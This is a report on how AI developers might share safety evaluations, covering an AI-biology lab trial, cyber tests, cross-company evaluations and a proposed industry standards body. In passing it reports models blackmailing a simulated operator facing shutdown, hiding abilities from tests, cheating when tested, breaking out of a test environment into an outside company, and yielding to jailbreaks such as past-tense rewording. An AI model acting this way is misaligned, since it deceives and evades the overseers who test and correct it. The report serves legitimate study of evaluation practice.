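# How AI developers could share safety testing: organisational models from other industries

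## What AI safety testing needs and why it is hard to share

AI safety testing checks whether an AI model can do dangerous things or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable ones. These developers worry about much the same dangers, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. A structured test for such a danger is called an evaluation, and whoever runs it, inside or outside the developer, is called an evaluator.

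AI developers worry about some of the same risks, so they run overlapping tests and each pay for similar work. Competitors in other industries have faced the same problem. Chemical companies, airlines, nuclear operators and chipmakers all found ways to pool tests or pass on confidential safety information, in some cases only after a law forced them to. How much AI developers could copy from them depends on what goes into an evaluation and which parts of it each party has reason to keep secret.

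### One evaluation from start to finish

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site tested in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills behind reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. A model may beat experts on written questions about biology and still be of little use to a novice doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) documents the evaluation unusually well.

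An evaluation starts with a theory of how harm would occur, then needs test items that stand in for it. Asking volunteers to build a pathogen would be irresponsible, so the team set five safer tasks, including growing human cells, assembling rings of DNA and producing a virus that causes no disease. They kept the materials for these tasks biologically unconnected. The team also needed a controlled environment, with a secure laboratory and laptops that blocked all known AI tools for half of the participants.

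The trial also needed 153 novices, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and an independent statistician to assign them to groups. Two couriers collected and mixed both groups' samples so that the scorers could not tell who had used AI. Access to the models was also essential. The 77 participants in the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous questions and answers) switched off.

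Four of those 77 completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 who had only the internet. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The team later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial boost). The planners had expected 18.8% and 40.4% of the two groups to finish, and with so few successes the team could conclude little more from the trial. The chat logs were still useful because they showed models recommending wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which helps explain why the AI group struggled to assemble DNA.

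So the trial, though very careful, gave an unclear answer that was already dated when it was published. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling newer models. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR compared this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. A summary of the same essay, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, identifies a shortage of talent, above all of people who can run the operation, as a bigger obstacle than money.

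A test of hacking ability can require a lot of computing power, but no volunteers or laboratory. The British government's AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's April 2026 model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the ten attempts could use a billion. The heaviest user in the biology trial used 1.4 million in eight weeks.

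The model was also still improving as it approached the limit, so the test did not measure the most it could do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), with compute budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits on some benchmarks but rose little on others, and newer models generally benefited more from the extra compute. Testing a model with too little compute can therefore make it look safer than it is.

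An evaluation needs test items, software, isolated environments, computing power, expert staff, access to the model, and records of results and incidents. The environments must be isolated because models can attack outside systems during a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Some of this infrastructure is already shared. The British institute gives away Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests. Test items, model access and results are harder to share because, unlike such software, they can reveal information about a model or a pathogen.

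### Secrecy on both sides

Developers have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away from an unreleased model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access is full access to the model, including all its internals.

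Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find more, since extra training can bring out abilities that questions alone did not trigger, but this access also exposes more sensitive information. An evaluator who sees the model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture. A full account of the training data would help a rival copy the model, and a report on weak spots in the filters would help an attacker. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, and expect confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms to contain the risk, as they do in other industries. They base this judgement on analogy and do not measure how often leaks occur.

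Internal test results are also hard to get. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such an assurance is useful, but METR could hardly check it without seeing the results.

Evaluators also keep some material secret, partly because a good test of weapons knowledge shows which knowledge matters. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biosecurity evaluations, publishes two as examples and restricts access to the full set. The other reason is contamination. A model trained on the questions can score well from memory, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that this inflates apparent capability. In a safety test, that error produces a false alarm. A more serious risk is that a developer who has the questions could train a model to fail them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*,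 by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites research in which models learned to hide particular abilities from capability tests.

Running a test puts one of these two sets of secrets at risk, because either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers or the developer sends its model to the evaluator's. Usually the evaluator sends its questions. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from before February 2025, therefore calls for non-logging guarantees, which are promises that the developer will keep no record of what the evaluator sent. The institute also wanted to share enough for developers to trust its results without revealing its full method, and it gave each company and each testing exercise a code name.

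Outsiders cannot check sealed tests for flaws. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that some benchmarks built on genetic sequences can be solved from crude statistics such as sequence length. A flaw like that could go unnoticed for a long time in a test that nobody else may read. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies and customers to study the effect of keeping test items private. Private items narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Because the companies were simulated, this result is at best a hypothesis, but it counts against treating secrecy as a cure for bad measurement.

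### What hidden information does to a market

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. One result is adverse selection, which George Akerlof explained in 1970 using the market for used cars. Suppose 100 careful owners each have a car worth $10,000 to a buyer and won't sell for less than $8,000, while 100 careless owners each have a car worth $4,000 to a buyer and would accept $3,000. If buyers could tell the cars apart, all 200 would sell.

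Buyers cannot tell the good cars from the bad ones, so they offer at most the average value, $7,000. The careful owners want at least $8,000, so they keep their cars. Buyers work out that only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $4,000 at most. As a result, a hundred sales that would each have gained buyer and seller a combined $2,000 do not happen. More generally, if a share p of the owners is careful, buyers will pay up to 4,000 + 6,000p dollars, which reaches $8,000 only when p is at least two thirds.

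A developer that tests thoroughly resembles the careful car owner. Customers see its published scores but cannot judge the effort behind them. Regulators, as Dave and colleagues describe them, also work from public signals and incident reports. If thorough testing earns no better price, the thorough developer bears the expense alone. Something similar could happen in a pool of shared tests, where the developer with the weakest tests has the most to gain from a swap and the one with the best has the most reason to stay out. The analogy is limited because a bad car harms its buyer, whereas the victims of an engineered pathogen may not be customers of any AI developer. Even perfectly informed buyers might therefore pay too little for safety.

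Moral hazard arises when, after a deal is struck, one party takes less care because another bears part of the consequences and cannot monitor it. A developer that expects outsiders to catch its mistakes may test less itself, and a contractor that hopes for more work may not look hard for problems. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on steady demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Poor effort is hard to detect in safety testing because a low score can mean either that the model is harmless or that the evaluator stopped at a small token budget. McFadyen and colleagues want every report to show how scores change with the computing allowed, which would expose at least that shortcut.

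In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because the company pays while the benefits spread to everyone. They distinguish public goods from club goods. Neither is diminished by use, but only club goods allow their owners to exclude outsiders. Active Site's published trial is a public good, so developers that gave it nothing can free ride, meaning they benefit without paying. If only paying members had received the results, the trial would have been a club good. Test items fit neither category well, because each additional user adds a chance of a leak, and a leak makes the items worth less to everyone.

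In 1962, Kenneth Arrow described the disclosure paradox, in which a buyer cannot value information before seeing it and has no need to pay after seeing it. Anyone selling a secret test set, or a newly found way around a model's filters, faces this problem. Some of the secrets used in hacking tests already have a market price. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

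### What sharing saves

Suppose that n firms each need a test with a fixed cost F. Separately they spend nF. If they build it once, they spend F, plus a cost of coordination C and an expected cost of leaks L. Sharing therefore saves

(n − 1)F − C − L.

In an invented example, five developers each need a test that costs $2 million. Running it once instead of five times saves $8 million, but coordination costs $1.5 million. There is also a 10% chance of a leak that would do $30 million of damage, so L is $3 million. Sharing therefore saves the five a net $3.5 million. If the chance of a leak were 25%, they would lose $1 million by sharing. They break even at about 22%.

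The invented F is close to the actual cost of the Active Site trial. For a test costing $0.4 million, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, five firms would save $1.6 million before coordination costs, which would use up nearly all of the saving. The obvious tests to share are expensive ones with harmless contents. The formula leaves out costs that recur with every model, which can be large. Five developers sharing a hacking test would still need up to a billion tokens for each model they tested.

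It also leaves out who pays. Split equally among the five firms, construction and coordination come to $700,000 per firm. If the results are public and one firm stays away, that firm pays nothing and the other four pay $875,000 each, which is still far less than $2 million.

Sharing safety tests could avoid a lot of duplicated work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of AI help with biological tasks, including one by OpenAI with 100 people, one by Anthropic with eight, a laboratory pilot with ten and a computer-based study with 57 novices. Their designs differ, so nobody can simply pool the results. Agreeing on one design would itself take coordination, and researchers disagree about fundamentals. Active Site planned for a formal comparison of success rates, whereas *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real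 biological laboratory* (2025), a report on another pilot, rejects statistical power as a goal for such studies and recommends rich description of how people use the system.

Active Site's trial shows that developers can overcome this problem. It covered three developers' models, and staff from six AI companies helped with design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the funding and had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. But conditions were favourable, because the tasks contained no dangerous secrets, the models were already on the market, and no product launch depended on the results.

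### Six ways to organise testing

Other industries have used six broad forms of organisation, each of which puts the secrets in different hands.

| Form | Who tests | Who sees confidential material | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | The developer's own staff | The developer alone | Conflict of interest; each firm repeats the work |
| Hired contractor | An outside firm that the developer pays | The contractor, under a confidentiality agreement | The contractor wants the next job |
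| Broker | An intermediary, or the parties themselves with the broker holding the data | The broker, which passes on only an agreed result | Everyone relies on the broker's honesty and security |
| Consortium | A body that several firms fund and govern together | Members, as far as their rules allow | Free riding; leaks between rivals |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Members, with checks by an industry-funded body that can punish them | The body's inspectors | Leniency towards the firms that fund it |
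| Compulsory sharing | Often the firm that needed the test first | The regulator, and rivals where the law entitles them | Too little payment discourages the first tester |

Real arrangements mix these forms, and a broker can be a technical system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how SecureDNA, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, compares a customer's sequence with a database of hazardous ones without revealing either. Governments can take several of the roles. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a public body develops alone, those it develops with contractors and those it funds through grants. They cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes, which found that public bodies, or private auditors appointed by those bodies, did more of the auditing where risks were high and information was sensitive. The comparison also found that too much public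 involvement may reduce efficiency.

### The shortage of time, computing and access in 2026

The AI Security Institute estimates that outside evaluators need a few days to run quick automated checks, or one to two weeks including quality control and a report. Tests with manual work by specialists also take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, with full expert probing and sometimes human trials, can take several weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Yet outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, which is enough time for little more than the quick checks.

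Other testers had longer access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded two to three weeks of continuous access, including to versions without filters or safety training, in what appears to be OpenAI's entry. By the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios that they got days instead of weeks, and that they often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. Testers have an interest in making this complaint, and the article gives no counts, but it fits the documented cases from the year before.

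Computing limits add to the pressure on evaluators, because harder tests need longer runs than a capped connection allows. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, added that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. He said evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer even if it takes no money from it.

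Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, well before release. Starting tests earlier would give evaluators more time, but it would require giving outsiders access to unfinished models. Current testing periods before launch are too short for an eight-week laboratory trial. GovAI proposes running such trials independently of release dates, about every six months, with dedicated teams. METR suggests that AI companies could pool contributions to pay for them.

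## Agreements among AI developers on shared testing

AI developers already pool some money and safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for the Active Site trial. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and in 2026 they and Google began planning a body to set common testing standards. Each step requires more trust between rivals than the last, and the most demanding steps still seemed to be at the planning stage in December 2026.

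### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must develop models at or near the most capable level and show a commitment to making them safe. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers were not among those six.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A trick that gets past one model's filters often works on another's, so a warning from a rival can be valuable, and it reveals little about how the rival built its model.

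These warnings are a club good because only members are entitled to them. That limits free riding, but outsiders cannot tell how often members use the agreement or whether anyone has withheld a warning. A member with an embarrassing discovery has the most reason to keep quiet, and its rivals may never find out.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to study risks and develop evaluations. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. That amount would pay for about five trials like Active Site's, so the fund could support developing tests but could hardly pay for repeating large trials with every new generation of models.

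The Forum also publishes reports on how its members test their models. It does not examine those models before release, inspect its members or punish them, so it is a consortium rather than a self-regulatory organisation. Members choose whether to follow its advice on evaluations, and no outsider checks whether they do.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. In August they published separate reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

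OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Both companies used an API (application programming interface), the connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model. This was black-box access, but each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would otherwise have interrupted the tests.

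OpenAI's tests covered four subjects:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret when a user tried to extract it.
- **Jailbreaks**, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini. Rewording a harmful request as a question about the past was among the tricks that worked on them.
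- **Factual questions without web access.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers.
- **Scheming**, meaning deception or rule-breaking in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret as a safety score because a model that declines most questions makes few false statements but is also less useful. OpenAI added that the Claude models were often wrong when they did answer.

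Anthropic focused on how models behave in simulated situations. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because they cooperated with simulated requests for help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator who was about to shut them down.

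A company has an interest in finding fault with a competitor, so Anthropic's favourable judgement of o3 is more credible than its criticisms of GPT-4o. But the criticisms were still useful to OpenAI. A developer gets used to its own tests and may train its models, even unintentionally, to do well on them. A rival's tests don't have this problem, at least the first time.

The exercise was not a ranking of the two companies, because they used different tests, each knew its own models better than the other's, and ordinary customers might not have seen the same behaviour with the usual safeguards in place. The tests focused on misbehaviour and included nothing like the biology trial, where sharing could save the most money. Each company mostly reused tests it had already built, so the exercise provided a second opinion but did not reduce costs.

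The most serious limit was that both companies tested only released models. If Anthropic had found a grave danger in GPT-4o, millions of people would already have been using the model. The results were also slightly dated by the time the reports came out, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.

### The cross-testing pact of 2026

A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a more formal, legally binding agreement, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and could look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the other's data from the tests.

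A contract could make access more dependable. In August 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI were finishing their joint evaluation, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said publicly that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but a company can withdraw a public promise more easily than it can break a contract.

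The rule against keeping data protects both companies if it covers both the questions and the answers. A developer that tests a rival's model collects thousands of answers that could help train a competing model, and it also reveals its test questions to the rival.

But evaluators need records. Suppose OpenAI tests a Claude model, deletes the conversations and reports that the model sabotaged one task in 200. Anthropic could not check whether OpenAI's software had misjudged some cases, and OpenAI could not compare the conversations with the next model's behaviour. The companies could solve this by letting the tested developer or a broker keep the disputed conversations, though Rai mentions neither solution.

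The reported terms would also leave the main weakness of the 2025 exercise in place, because they cover commercial models, which customers can already use. They also do not include relaxing safeguards. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary customer could get out of the product, while testing with them off shows what the model could do if somebody found a way around them, which matters more for judging the worst case.

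On 22 September 2026, Rai described the pact as unfinished. Neither company seems to have announced signing it, so it is safest to treat the pact as a proposal.

Even a signed pact would be hard to extend to the whole industry. If every pair of developers signed a contract and tested each other's models, n developers would need n(n − 1)/2 contracts and n(n − 1) sets of tests. Two developers would need one contract and two sets of tests, while six would need 15 and 30. If all six dealt with a central body instead, they would need only six contracts, and the body could run one set of tests on each developer's models.

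### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before the public could use them (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would have to attract excellent technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

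The idea had support in government at first. On 20 July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one.

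Accounts differ slightly on why a draft executive order failed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts could be true, since the two executives' opposition may have reduced support within the administration. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more.

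The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were privately discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one.

*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch a safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The group's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most public information about the plan comes from anonymous sources in this report, and the details could easily have changed since.

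The authority 李 describes would support pre-release tests by outside evaluators and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have made, and certify independent auditors.

Common rules would help with incident reporting. If one developer reports every attempt by a model to leave its test environment and another reports only the successful ones, the more candid developer looks more dangerous. OpenAI made a similar argument for international standards in September. Rai reports that it wanted common systems for classifying and tracking incidents, and shared benchmarks for judging safeguards. It said such standards should not automatically become licensing requirements or compulsory approval before release.

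Common rules matter less if nobody enforces them. Stan notes that the companies have not set out what powers the authority would have. The authority could expel a member, publish a critical finding or refuse to certify an auditor, but without legal backing it could not stop a developer from leaving and releasing a model anyway.

### The dispute over who runs the tests

The working group planning the authority has not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. According to 李, some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want to supplement the ones it runs. Nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

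Developers would save the most money if the authority ran the tests. It could build an expensive test once, keep the questions secret from all developers and use the same amount of computing to test every model. Differences in method would no longer explain why one company's model looked safer than another's. Permanent staff could also prepare the next test between releases, which is hard for evaluators who get only a few days before a launch.

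There are two main reasons against having an authority run the tests itself. It would hold dangerous test questions and have access to several unreleased models, so a single break-in could expose every developer's secrets. The companies whose products it judged would also provide most of its funding. If a developer complained that a test was unfair, the authority would be defending its own work, whereas a body that only set standards could review the dispute from outside.

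Setting standards alone would be cheaper and quicker, but it would do little about the shortages that evaluators complained of in 2026. Certifying an auditor who has a week of access and a capped connection would not extend the week or raise the cap. To address these shortages, the standard would have to require a minimum testing period and computing budget, and developers would have to accept both.

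Some of the people under consideration already have roles in AI testing. The possible scientific advisers 李 names include Beth Barnes, who founded and leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Candidates for the top posts included former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The organisers had not approached everyone on the list.

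Both possible advisers would bring useful experience, but also conflicts of interest. METR could seek certification from the authority Barnes was advising, and Christiano would advise a body that sets rules for OpenAI. The field has few experts without such ties, so clear rules about who withdraws from which decisions would probably work better than banning advisers who have them.

### Membership and the risk of shutting out rivals

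Many competitors of the three companies planning the authority would be absent when it wrote its first rules. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies deciding what the rules are and whom they protect.

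Rules that apply to every developer can still shut out a competitor. Suppose certification costs $2 million per model. A developer that earns $10 billion from one model would spend 0.02% of its sales on certification. A small company with 20 specialised models, each earning $1 million, would have to spend $40 million, twice its sales.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this kind of argument against the legislation that Amodei proposed in late November. In an Axios article that appears as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks calls the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can absorb fixed costs that the many small companies building custom models cannot. A voluntary certificate could have the same effect as such a law if large customers or insurers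 began to insist on it.

A capability threshold would answer much of this objection. As 李 describes the plan, the authority would set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably stay outside the first round. They would come under the standards only if their models became capable enough. In the invented example, the small company would owe nothing while its 20 models stayed below the threshold.

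The threshold would not settle Gomez's complaint, because somebody still has to choose it. Small companies would pay for unnecessary tests if the authority set it too low, and dangerous models would go untested if it were too high. According to the Axios article, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. So a blanket exemption for small or open developers would be a poor solution too.

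The organisers could give the excluded companies seats on the committee that sets the threshold, or let a government body set it. They had not decided on membership rules when The Information's report appeared. Cooperation between such large competitors also raises questions under competition law, and Amodei has asked for limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

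Other critics doubt that the authority would accomplish much. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, without solving the problem. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to set up an expert agency that enforces safety testing by law. The agency would also address competition and surveillance, which a body run by AI developers has little reason to do.

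### Status in December 2026

The authority had probably not started work by early December 2026. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but neither the three companies nor any major news outlet seems to have confirmed it.

Later coverage also suggests that the authority was still only a plan. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart listed a FINRA-style body among the ideas that people had "floated". The Axios article, from the same day, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay. This evidence is weak because neither article examined whether the authority existed, but it would have been odd for both to omit a working authority. The companies had given themselves until early 2027, so they were not yet late.

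Meanwhile, the same companies have taken on obligations that the authority was supposed to help them meet. Under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unless the authority starts very soon, they will have to choose those auditors before it can certify any.

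Amodei now wants more than a voluntary body. On 30 November he suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and that the government be able to block a training run or a release. He argued that only a law could make every developer comply. The body Hassabis originally proposed and the Standards Authority could each still do the technical work in such a system.

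### Proposals for common limits

Some developers have suggested a deeper agreement, in which developers would use shared measurements to decide how far they may develop their models. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to capability limits and not cross them until researchers are better at understanding and monitoring models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but no other developer seems to have agreed to it.

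Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is inexpensive to measure and requires no laboratory or volunteers, and a developer can track it during training, long before an outside evaluator usually gets access to the model.

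To compare how well their models predict text, developers would have to measure prediction per character or per byte rather than per token, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word the same probability, since 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, but the second model's perplexity is only 4.

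Developers would also need a common text that none of their models had seen in training, and someone would have to keep it secret. Even then, perplexity would not capture many gains in ability. Further training, or extra computing power when the model is in use, can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki proposes other measurements alongside perplexity. For dangerous abilities, those would probably have to include the same costly evaluations that developers already struggle to share.

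## Outside evaluators that serve several AI developers

Developers can also let the same outside evaluator test all their models, so that no developer has to show its model to a rival. A few organisations already work this way. METR measures the length of tasks a model can finish on its own, Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Irregular tests hacking ability.

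Irregular, a commercial security company, has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most private evaluators are non-profits and estimates that the whole field, including government institutes, has a few hundred specialised staff. Some of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators that would gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so its case for auditing deserves some caution. Its account of how testing worked up to December 2025 is more reliable, because several co-authors have done the testing.

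### Who pays the evaluator

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Commercial evaluators charge the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an evaluator's pay should never depend on the result, but accept that this rule would not be enough. An evaluator may still want the next contract, and other industries have repeatedly had problems when companies chose their own auditors.

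Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An AI evaluator that worked only for developers of the most capable models would struggle to meet that standard. It would need seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15% and ten to get down to 10%, and there may not be that many such developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or having evaluators do more work for other kinds of customers.

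### What evaluators may see and publish

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. The British and American government institutes, METR and Apollo Research had more. Some of them could test versions of a model with fewer safeguards or read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Evaluators rarely or never saw training data or a model's internals.

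Even a black-box connection could be unreliable. Developers sometimes updated a model during a test, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator. An evaluator who put 500 questions to one version and 500 to another would report an average score that doesn't describe either version.

A contract usually settles who owns the results and who may publish them, and outsiders rarely see its terms. Developers therefore have a lot of influence over what the public learns. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on an evaluator's data, so running a secret test even once could put it into training data and ruin it.

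Evaluators have begun to agree on common terms. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and should choose their own methods. If every evaluator insisted on the same terms, a developer would gain less by looking for a lenient one. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements.

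An evaluator can also check confidential material on the public's behalf. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's own account of what it had left out.

### Government testers

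Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute in Britain and CAISI in the United States, so neither depends on developers' fees. In August 2024 CAISI, then under another name, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It signed further agreements in 2026. The two institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is good evidence that outside testing can do more than confirm a company's own results. But they too depend on developers to grant access voluntarily.

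Governments, like companies, can be secretive about testing. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. A secret framework makes a poor common standard because evaluators and smaller developers who have not seen it cannot follow it, though there may be good reasons to keep weapons tests secret.

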